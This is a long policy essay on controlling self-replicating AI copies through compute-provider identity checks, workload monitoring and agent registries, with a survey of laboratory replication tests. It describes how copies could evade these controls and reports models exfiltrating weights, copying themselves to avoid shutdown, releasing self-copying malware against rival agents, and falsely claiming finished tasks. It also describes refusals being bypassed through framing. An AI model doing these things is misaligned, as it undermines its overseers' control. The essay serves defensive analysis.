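A copy with a willing human sponsor can pass an identity check without any deception. The sponsor shows a real document, pays with a real card and hands the account to the agent. Under most versions of a replication ban, the sponsor's approval may even make the copy legal. The check is still useful because it gives the authorities a person to hold responsible if the copy causes harm or makes further copies that nobody approved. That may deter a company or a careful hobbyist, but it will do less to deter someone who wants to release a self-replicating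 AI and doesn't mind being named.

Shell companies make the responsible person harder to find. A provider can check a company's beneficial owners, but only by comparing what it is told with company registers, and the listed owner may be a stand-in. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on their riskiest customers, and Heim and colleagues think providers may need similar methods against well-funded actors who hide their identity. A provider might do this for a customer who wants 60,000 GPUs, but it is very unlikely to do so for one who wants a single GPU, even though that customer could be a copy of an AI.

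The identity on file for a hijacked account is genuine but belongs to the victim. An established customer may also have a large quota and no tight spending cap, which would let the intruder use more compute than a new account would allow. Checking again when something changes on the account offers better protection. For example, if an account has only ever hosted a website, a provider could ask the verified owner to confirm its first GPU rental, using a contact method that someone with the stolen login can't change.

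### Payment without a bank

Card payments and bank transfers go through companies that already check identities. Qu and colleagues expect self-sustaining agents to rely on cryptocurrency instead, because an agent has no legal identity to show a bank. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, and no company can disable the wallet the way a bank can freeze an account. Some cloud services and some sellers of model access already accept cryptocurrency. Frameworks such as x402 and Google's AP2 let software start a payment itself.

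Cryptocurrency weakens payment checks, but a provider that accepts it can still demand an identity document, and a rule could require one however the customer pays. The gap is at services that accept payments from software without checking anyone's identity. Free hosting leaves a similar gap for API-dependent copies because it creates no payment trail.

What the authorities could do about the money depends on how a family of copies holds it. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, an arrangement Qu and colleagues describe, the developer can cut them off by withdrawing the funds, and a court could presumably order this. If each copy has its own wallet, nobody can cut off the whole family that way. Qu and colleagues suggest giving the authorities power to freeze or seize an agent's funds, which would work where the money passes through a company that obeys the order. They also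 suggest adding friction to fully automated transactions. For a provider, that could mean having a person approve each new account's first GPU rental.

### Controls at the model company

The designs from 2023 and 2024 barely cover API-dependent copies. Heim and Egan limit their proposals to customers who use advanced AI chips, but an API-dependent copy can run on an ordinary web server. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the same four roles could apply to them.

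A model company is in a better position than a web host to stop a copy of an agent that calls a hosted model. The method for tracing agents to their owners in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) relies on the fact that every request to a hosted model is logged against an account. This is true of both closed models and open-weight models that a company runs for its customers. If 50 copies share one account, closing it cuts off all 50, wherever their web servers are. The copies also share the account's usage limit, so each additional copy leaves less for the others. The method cannot trace agents whose operators run the model themselves.

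Model companies already have some of these controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four large vendors identify the accounts behind requests and keep logs, in varying depth. It distinguishes these measures from the full identity checks that regulators require of banks. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents only in defined circumstances.

One case suggests how easily customers can get around controls on individual accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era*. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not have looked unusual on any one of them. Two months later Anthropic introduced checks with a passport and a selfie. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in presenting Anthropic's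 checks as a response to the fraud. Still, the case shows that people could open thousands of accounts at a leading AI company, and an AI making more and more copies of itself would need to do the same.

### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies strongly opposed the US plans. They argued that the checks would be extremely expensive and hard to carry out, The Record reported, and that sophisticated attackers would get past them with fake identities, making the effort meaningless. Amazon co-led an industry report against the policy, according to another article in The Record. The government replied that the checks were crucial for disrupting hackers who rent American servers.

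The companies are probably right about the most capable attackers, but a check can slow replication without stopping everyone. A hacker may need only one good false identity, while a family of copies that keeps losing accounts needs a steady supply of them. Anything that makes each new account slower or more expensive to open limits how fast the family can grow. This argument gets weaker as AI systems get better at producing false identities, and it doesn't apply to copies that spread by breaking into machines.

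The privacy objection is more serious. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a finding by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme would cover a small number of large companies, and that laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. That is a good answer for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but not for a scheme that checks everyone who rents a GPU, because many of those customers are individuals.

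Customers abroad have the added worry of US surveillance. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign journalist or opposition group might reasonably hesitate to send identity documents to an American cloud company. The credentials proposed in *How to Count AIs* offer a partial solution. A business would normally see only the registered entity, and investigators could find out who is behind it when they needed to. Somebody would still have to store the link between the entity and whoever is behind it, but each provider would not need to keep its own passport scans.

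Banking gives an idea of what thorough checks can cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on complying with rules against financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They expected their own scheme to be cheap because its high threshold would limit it to very few customers. If an automated document check cost $2 per customer and a full ownership investigation cost $500 (both figures are illustrative), checking a million customers would cost $2 million with the document check and $500 million with the investigation. The first sum is small for an industry of this size, but the cheaper check is also easier to fool.

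The fixed costs would burden small providers most, since they have fewer customers to spread them over. Heim and colleagues worry that regulation could strengthen the largest cloud companies for this reason. But if governments exempted small providers, copies could move to them. The earlier growth example suggests that a small share of copies outside the controls can keep the whole population growing.

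A legal duty to check customers also has to be enforced. US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but according to Egan and Heim, compliance stayed low until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

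Chip makers might be able to pressure small providers faster than regulators can. Faisal reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out, to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips. Nvidia does this because of scarce supply and export controls, and a customer list doesn't prove that anyone has verified the customers. But a company that can withhold new GPUs could make identity checks a condition of sale, even for providers that no regulator has inspected yet. It would have less influence over providers that rent out GPUs they already own, and many copies could run on older GPUs.

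## Proposed monitoring of unattended AI workloads

Once a copy of an AI is running in an account that has passed an identity check, the provider has to pick it out from everything else its customers run. The provider already collects a lot of information about its customers, but most of it describes how hard their machines are working, while a replication ban depends on whether a person approved the work.

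### What a provider can see from outside

Besides billing records and traffic volumes, a provider can record the addresses a machine sends data to. It also handles management calls, which are requests to start, stop or enlarge machines and to create access keys. It can measure power draw, and many providers also measure how busy each chip and its memory are.

When a model started a copy of itself, the provider would see a transfer about the size of the model's weights, often tens of gigabytes, followed by a GPU with most of its memory in use. But an engineer who installed the same model for a customer-service chatbot would produce the same pattern.

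To learn what a program is for, the provider would have to inspect the code, the weights, or the prompts and answers. It often has the technical means to do so, but contracts, privacy law and the design of its own systems normally prevent this. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* discusses a compromise in which software uses privacy-preserving techniques to scan a targeted subset of customers for signs of misuse, but expresses doubt that this would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required.

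Ordinary encryption hides the contents of traffic and stored files but leaves volumes and addresses visible. Confidential computing also keeps data encrypted in memory while the machine works on it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested an Nvidia and Intel system in which this protection covers the weights, prompts, answers and links between GPUs. Tools that record what each GPU operation does also switch off in that system.

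Running a model this way slowed it by only about 1–3% when engineers configured it well, though with standard software the slowdown could reach 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. If their figures are roughly right, the slowdown will not stop many customers from using it.

| Information | Ordinary rented machine | Confidential machine |
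|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and hours | Visible | Visible |
| Management calls | Visible | Visible |
| Network volume and destinations | Visible | Visible |
| Power draw | Visible with a meter | Visible with a meter |
| Detailed readings from the chip | Often visible | Limited |
| Code, weights, prompts and answers | Only by inspection | Hidden |

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that confidential mode doesn't guarantee a reliable account of the resources a GPU uses. A power meter outside the machine should still work, since Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode didn't increase energy use.

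A government could forbid small customers to use confidential computing, but the same encryption helps protect closed models from theft, and a thief could use stolen weights to start a copy. Using the technology for enforcement may be better. A confidential machine can produce a signed record of the software it loaded at launch, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use such records to prove specific facts about their work without revealing code or data. For example, a customer might prove that a machine had started with an approved program. That proof would be weaker evidence if an agent on the machine later downloaded and ran other programs.

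### Telling kinds of work apart

Most recent research on classifying workloads focuses on detecting whether a GPU is training a model, because it grew out of proposals to limit training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine basic readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia GPUs once a second. They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the largest data-centre ones. Their classifier recognised whether a GPU was training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. When evaders who had studied how an earlier version worked used methods new to the classifier, it caught only 43–87% of their training.

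Whoever controls the software that produces these readings could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

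The three-way split is more useful for a replication ban, which concerns running models. If a customer claimed to be rendering films and the probe showed a language model, the provider would have a reason to ask questions. Fitting probes to every GPU would be a large job, but a provider has access to its own hardware, which an outside inspector may not. The disguises in both studies were all meant to hide training, so the studies do not measure how well a provider could spot someone trying to hide a running model.

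Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared a GPU's activity with what its operator had declared. The method needs recordings only of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate. Kimpson used one GPU and a model of only 168 million parameters. The method also depends on honest recordings. If an operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can miss later training.

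A provider could use customers' declarations of what they run to notice when a machine starts doing a different kind of work, as it might after a hijacking. Declarations would not help the provider detect a self-replicated AI on the machine of a customer who truthfully declares a language model, since the AI's copy would also run as a language model.

WAVE, a system that Rahman and Tajdari describe, comes closer to recognising what a copy runs. It identifies different kinds of running model with 87–93% accuracy, but collecting the readings makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Even a version with perfect accuracy and no slowdown would show only that a machine was running, say, a Qwen model, which many customers may do legitimately.

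None of these methods finds API-dependent copies on web servers without GPUs. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied the related problem of finding AI agents that employees have installed on company laptops without permission. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI. Two rules based only on program behaviour flagged all the harmless twins. Their detector also identified the remote service and read settings stored on the laptop, so it flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. They tested it on only 12 artificial agents and one workstation.

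A web host normally can't read those settings, so it must rely mainly on the address of the remote service. A connection to a model company shows that a program uses a language model, but such use is now very common. Canale and Soulis cite a count of more than 1.1 million public code repositories that include software for calling a language model.

A copy is unlikely to stand out by its size either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that misuse may not always need enough computing to look exceptional to a provider, and one copy on one GPU wouldn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a single actor may control many seemingly unrelated customers and split a large job between them. Copies wouldn't need to split a job, because each account would hold a complete copy.

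### What counts as unattended

A provider can easily see that nobody has logged in to a machine for a month, but that is true of many well-run servers. Companies automate backups, overnight payments and software updates so that nobody has to log in. They use AI agents in the same way. A customer-service agent might answer messages for weeks while its owner reads only a monthly summary.

It matters more whether anyone checks what the agent does, but the checking happens on the owner's side, where the provider can't see it. Checking can also fade gradually. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from publicly available information, reports an interview with a software engineer who linked recent cloud outages to developers who had trusted agents with too much freedom, reviewed their work less and less carefully, and lost track of what the agents had done. The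 agents had not escaped, and it would be hard to say when they became unattended.

A provider can establish who is responsible for a machine more easily than whether anyone is watching it, because it can ask who is responsible. If a named person replies that the machine is theirs and that they want it to keep running, the provider can reasonably treat it as attended, without needing to know whether it runs AI.

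An owner who replies may not have approved every copy, though. Alice, from the earlier example, might answer for her account without knowing that her agent had started a second server in it. The provider should therefore list every machine in the account and ask her to confirm each one. An approved copy can also become unattended later, if its owner dies or goes bankrupt, even though nobody broke the replication ban when it started.

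### Signals and their innocent explanations

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has published a list of warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper borrows a method from military intelligence that separates indicators from indications. An indicator is an event that would be a warning if it happened, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

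The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal) and drift in a model's behaviour. An observer can recognise most of these only by seeing what the model writes or how it reasons. A model company can often see this, but a compute provider normally can't.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most promising behaviour for a compute provider to monitor. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would look for anomalous API calls, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to send data out. The table lists these four signs first, then three more based on how a copy of an AI would use a rented machine.

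| Signal | What a copy might be doing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous API calls | Starting machines or creating access keys | New software, or automatic scaling when demand rises |
| Unexpected network connections | Contacting another copy or a model company | A new supplier |
| Unusual permission requests | Seeking administrator rights or more GPUs | A growing business |
| Large outbound transfer | Sending weights to another machine | A backup, or a move to another provider |
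| GPU busy day and night | Running its model continuously | A chatbot with customers in many time zones |
| No human login for weeks | Running with nobody in charge | A server that its owner has automated |
| Many similar machines in contact | Coordinating with other copies | An ordinary computing cluster |

Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than one, but perhaps not by much, because innocent activity can also produce several at once. A start-up launching an AI product may ask for more GPUs, connect to new services, start machines automatically and run them overnight, all in the same week.

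*Signals in the Noise* suggests that a spreading agent would leave network traces like those of a swarm of bots. An agent that broke into a machine would also probably fix the weakness it had used, to keep other intruders out. The paper finds no direct analogue for this in human attacks, which seems too strong, since criminals who take over servers have also fixed weaknesses to shut out rivals. And when a server's security holes are suddenly fixed, it is usually because its administrator has installed an update. The paper also warns that some break-ins may leave traces that only the victim can see, so other people learn of them only if the victim reports them.

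Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental loss of control). The levels describe the situation across AI systems in general, so they could help a government decide how much monitoring to require, but a provider can't use them to decide whether to suspend a particular customer.

### Ten copies among a million accounts

Suppose ten of a provider's million accounts host a rogue copy. The provider's detector catches 90% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. These figures are illustrative and probably optimistic, since Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate was three times as high on what seems an easier question.

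The detector finds nine of the ten copies but also flags about 10,000 innocent accounts, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Staff would need nearly 1,700 hours to spend ten minutes on each flag. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only nine innocent accounts, or about one in 111,000.

Running the detector more often would produce more false alarms. If it ran every day and its errors were independent, it would flag about 26% of innocent customers at least once in a month. In practice it would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly. The provider could exempt customers it had already checked, but would then miss a copy that later appeared in one of their accounts.

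No provider will suspend 10,000 customers to stop nine copies, so providers need a second check. They could write to the person accountable for each flagged account and ask them to confirm the machines. The table is based on the assumptions that every innocent customer who replies in time clears the account and that none of the nine copies produces a convincing reply.

| Innocent customers who reply in time | Innocent accounts still flagged | Copies as a share of accounts still flagged |
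|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 47% |

Even a 99% response rate would leave 11 innocent accounts that hadn't replied for every copy, and real customers go on holiday, ignore automated messages or take them for fraud. Silence alone is therefore a poor reason to close an account, but it does reduce the number that staff need to examine. At a 95% response rate, about 500 accounts would remain, and a team of 25 could check them in two and a half working days at an hour per account.

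While waiting for an account's owner to reply, the provider could block the account from starting new machines but leave the existing ones running. This would do little harm to most innocent customers, but it could hurt a business that needs more machines during a busy period. It would also keep an AI copy from multiplying within that account, but the copy could still open another account elsewhere.

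The deadline for replies can't be long, because in the earlier growth example the population grows if copies last more than 7.2 days on average. If the provider allows one day for detection and three for a reply, the copies it catches last four days. To keep the overall average below 7.2 days, the 10% it misses must last less than 36 days on average. With a week for replies, the copies would last eight days and the population would grow even if the detector caught every one, unless the provider restricted their accounts in the meantime.

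The provider could also search a smaller group of accounts. Suppose 20,000 accounts rented their first GPU in the past month, and eight of the ten copies are running in them. The same detector would find about seven copies and raise 200 false alarms, so one flag in 29 would be right. This is much better, but the search would miss copies in long-established GPU accounts and on servers without GPUs.

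A copy with a willing human sponsor would pass this second check as easily as the one at sign-up, because the sponsor would reply.

### Registering agents and naming a responsible person

Some proposals would make customers responsible for showing that their agents are authorised. Of these, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) covers replication in the most detail. In its design, an independent registry links every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Legal terms written partly as computer code set out what the agent may do, and separate software checks each action against these terms before it takes effect.

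Blycha and colleagues treat replication as one of these governed events. The owner decides in advance whether and why an agent may copy itself, how many copies it may make and where they may run. The terms also limit what the copies may do and spend. Each copy gets a temporary credential and its own entry, listed under the agent that created it. If the owner revokes the original agent's authority, its copies lose theirs too. An agent can't approve requests from a copy it has made.

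Under this proposal, a standing permission would count as human approval, which the replication bans leave unclear. A web service could therefore keep adding copies of its agent within the limits its owner had set.

The main benefit for a compute provider is that it could check an agent's credential instead of interpreting its behaviour. If the provider refused machines to agents without a valid credential, a copy would lose access by default when nobody renewed its credential. But the provider would still have to know which customers were running agents. An unregistered copy could look like an ordinary program, which brings back the problem of behavioural twins.

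Many innocent customers would also fail to register, some because they don't know what they are running. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that companies' security programmes detect only about a third of the AI in use. Suppose 200,000 of the provider's million accounts run agents and 95% of them register. That leaves 10,000 innocent accounts unregistered, as many as the detector wrongly flagged. Registration still has an advantage over detection because the provider can reduce this number with reminders and penalties, which would not correct a detector's errors.

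Providers could more simply re-verify every account periodically, whether or not it runs AI, and have the responsible person confirm each machine. They would then not need to recognise agents. This rule would not limit how many copies an agent may make, and it would inconvenience many customers who have never used an agent, but a provider could introduce it without waiting for a national registry.

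Under either rule, the responsible person might approve everything without looking. Blycha and colleagues note that people who review many requests tire and start approving them by reflex. Their design limits how many requests a group of copies can send and can suspend further copying until the person has caught up. They accept that no software can ensure the person reviews the requests properly.

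Delay would also weaken registration. Blycha and colleagues point out that agents created before the rule takes effect, and their copies, would have no record of who made them. A registry that opened after millions of agents were already running would therefore start with a large backlog of agents whose owners might be hard to find or no longer exist.

Blycha and colleagues plan simulations but have not yet tested how well the design works. They also acknowledge that the design can't prevent an open-weight model from copying itself onto hardware outside the scheme. Banks and other businesses that check registration could refuse to deal with such a copy, making it harder for the copy to get money or rent more machines.

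## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

How well identity checks and monitoring work depends on how an AI gets the machine for its next copy. It has to open an account and pay to rent a machine, but not to break into one. Researchers have tested both routes in laboratories since 2025, along with the easier case in which the AI already has access to the second machine.

### Renting a machine

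Most of the evidence on AI systems renting computing power comes from *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in all, and ran them on five leading models. In one family, a model had to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and verify it by email and text message. In another, it had to pass an identity check using a selfie and a fake identity document with a matching photo. The researchers ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated the cloud and payment companies where they could.

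The models handled the commercial tasks well. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* blog post, they navigated providers' websites, chose machines of a suitable size and paid in cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity check completely, often because the documents they made were very crude.

This is the most direct evidence that an identity check could stop a copy, but it is now old. The institute expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because much better image generators came out soon after it ran the tests. The check it used was also simpler than checking identities against an official register.

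The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which give the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of them reaches 50%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 0.5. Limiting retries would therefore lower the chance of success here too.

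RepliBench gives stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that fails an essential task probably can't complete the whole process, but one that passes every task separately may still fail when it has to do them in sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were still best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

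These results are a problem for provider controls because the models did best at the steps where a company could refuse them and had trouble with installation, which nobody can block. If the models get better at installing themselves, providers will have to rely more on identity checks.

### Copying onto a machine within reach

In a March 2025 study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave each of 32 AI systems a second machine and told it to copy itself there, without explaining how. The systems could already reach the second machine, so they did not have to rent one. For safety, the machines were software containers on a single physical server. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

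Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But each model made only ten attempts, so these rates are rough estimates. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from about 40% to 89% for the 123-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models, which ranked higher on public leaderboards, could do only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues couldn't fully compare the results because the companies had not published enough detail about the agent programs they used. Pan and colleagues' program made the model plan three steps ahead and write down what it still lacked. A regulator who relied on a developer's test with a weaker program could underestimate what the same model would do if someone else ran it with a stronger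 one.

Results also depend on what counts as a copy. In a test called *SOCK* (2025), eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, but *SOCK* counted even copying a file on the same machine as a simple form of self-replication. A ban limited to copies on another machine would allow such copying.

An identity check would not have interfered with the copying in the Fudan tests, since one verified customer could rent both machines. A GPU quota could have stopped it if the account had no second GPU to use.

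Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested a situation closer to the everyday use of agents. They put 21 versions of various models in charge of an online service on a computing cluster and told each to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down running instances of the service, including the agent itself. The instructions did not mention copying but told the agent to take "appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell.

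Eighteen of the 21 versions responded at least once by starting more instances, and 14 did so in at least half their runs. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of its runs. Adding instances often achieved nothing, because many agents added them in the same place and the automated process removed them. Only seven versions set up a separate deployment that the process did not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of runs without its extended reasoning mode.

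These agents probably would not have broken a replication ban. Their owner had given them permission and a reason to start instances, as with the web service that adds copies when demand rises. The closed models, such as GPT-4o, could only have made copies that depended on an API anyway.

But someone who removed copies one at a time would have missed the separate deployments. A provider could have stopped them all by suspending the whole account. The excess instances would also have exceeded any tight quota. The models in this test date from 2024 to mid-2025, so newer models may find the separate deployment more reliably.

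### Breaking into machines

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent had to break into a server, install a model there and leave it able to answer requests. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models installed a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Success in runs where it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
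|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (August and November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 33% | 27% |

Breaking into a server was often easier than getting a copy to run on it. The larger Qwen3.5 model took full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but in most of those it failed to get the new copy working. Some failures had simple causes, such as a file transfer that timed out, so a better agent program might raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

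The researchers also let the 27-billion-parameter model spread along a chain of four machines rented from three companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave it one instruction, on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine and copied itself there, then that copy did the same to the third, and the third to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

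The Palisade chain took about 54 minutes per copy. In the earlier growth example, providers had to keep the average life of a copy below 7.2 days. If every copy replicated at the Palisade pace, that limit would fall to 54 minutes. But Air and colleagues had prepared a vulnerable GPU server for each step, and a copy outside the lab would have to find its own.

Identity checks would not have helped here, because they don't detect hijacked machines. The provider could still have noticed the copy and shut it down, for instance by spotting the transfer of about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. Air and colleagues point out that the agents transferred files in several ways and set up each copy differently, which makes it harder to write a rule that recognises the copies.

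The next month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a test on a larger network. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so administrators can stop one by fixing the weaknesses it uses. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it targeted.

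The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines. On average, it found weaknesses in 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and placed working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. In a separate part of the study, the worm also exploited weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts once it had the published descriptions.

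Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. The worm is designed so that copies on the other 28 send their prompts to a model running on a captured GPU. These copies resemble ones that depend on a model company's API, except that no company can cut them off. A defender could disable many at once by finding and shutting down the GPU machines, but the copies can switch to any remaining captured GPU.

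The researchers did not have enough GPUs to run the full design in every trial, so in the main experiments all copies used a shared model service. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The model made too many mistakes when installing copies on its own, so the researchers supplied ready-made tools. With those tools, the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

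The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. The earlier growth example assumed that every new copy speeds up the spread. A network of 33 machines may be too small for that to happen, so the experiment can't show which pattern would hold on the internet.

A compute provider could isolate the infected machines only if the company rented them from that provider, and doing so would probably cut off a paying customer during an attack.

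### The objection about soft targets

Several outside experts thought the Palisade results sounded more alarming than they were. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called it "a worm with a planner attached". The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at servers with deliberate flaws. Experts also expected that transferring a model's large files across a monitored company network would attract attention.

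Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also knew which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. They reply that the new part of their work is what happens after the break-in, and that other research shows AI hacking skills improving separately.

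Guan and colleagues' test had the same problem to a lesser degree. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection. The researchers also deliberately did not teach the worm to hide. They argue that these limitations apply to their prototype and not to the kind of threat it represents.

The critics are right that an 81% success rate on a poorly defended target is very weak evidence of how well an attack would work on an ordinary server. But an attacker that can make many attempts doesn't need a high success rate. A copy that tried 100 machines a day and succeeded on 1% of them would make one new copy a day, about seven times the rate in the earlier growth example. However, its 99 failed break-ins a day would give defenders many chances to notice.

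The point about large transfers is more convincing for a company network than for a GPU rental business, whose customers move models of this size all the time. It also doesn't apply to most of the machines in Guan and colleagues' test, because they didn't need the weights. Future copies may also need smaller files. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looks at models small enough for cheap household devices.

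Companies can also be slow to detect intrusions. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days. Even with the slow doubling time of five days, a population would keep growing if its copies lasted 10 days on average.

### Ability and inclination

Most of these tests measure whether an AI can copy itself when told to. The evidence on whether it would do so without instructions is mixed.

In its December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although their ability to do so had risen greatly. Other researchers have seen attempts when they gave models a reason to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that over half the models it tested tried to copy themselves when an ordinary task on a computing cluster came under pressure. They also cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues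 trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. The model then sent out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Pan and colleagues reported some cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself before it happened.

Anthropic came across self-copying code while testing something else. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) concerns how AI agents behave when they have to share a workspace. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers gave each of three copies of the same Claude model its own machine and asked them to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed.

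Over four hours, agents based on each model tested concluded that the others were deliberately blocking them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and released malicious code that copied itself. Agents based on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of runs, though models of that class often locked the others out first. Older models more often ended the conflict by force or not at all.

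The code that spread was malware written by the agents, not a copy of Claude, so a replication ban would not cover it. The test is still useful evidence of the agents' inclinations, because they chose self-copying code to achieve an ordinary goal. The agents were also authorized to use those machines. An identity check would have found a legitimate customer, and a compute provider would have seen a few busy machines exchanging data. The company running the model was much better placed to notice the problem because it could read what the agents were doing.

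Tests can also underestimate a model's ability if the model is unwilling to do the task. On RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused after noticing that they were in a simulation. In the Palisade experiments, the larger Qwen3.5 model refused in 62% of runs against the first target and in none against the second.

A model's reluctance to copy itself offers limited protection because a person who wants it to replicate can work around that reluctance. Air and colleagues got past many refusals by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away. An AI that replicates on its own initiative might surprise its owner, who would then have good reason to help the provider stop it, but someone who releases one deliberately will have prepared for the provider's questions.

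### What nobody has measured

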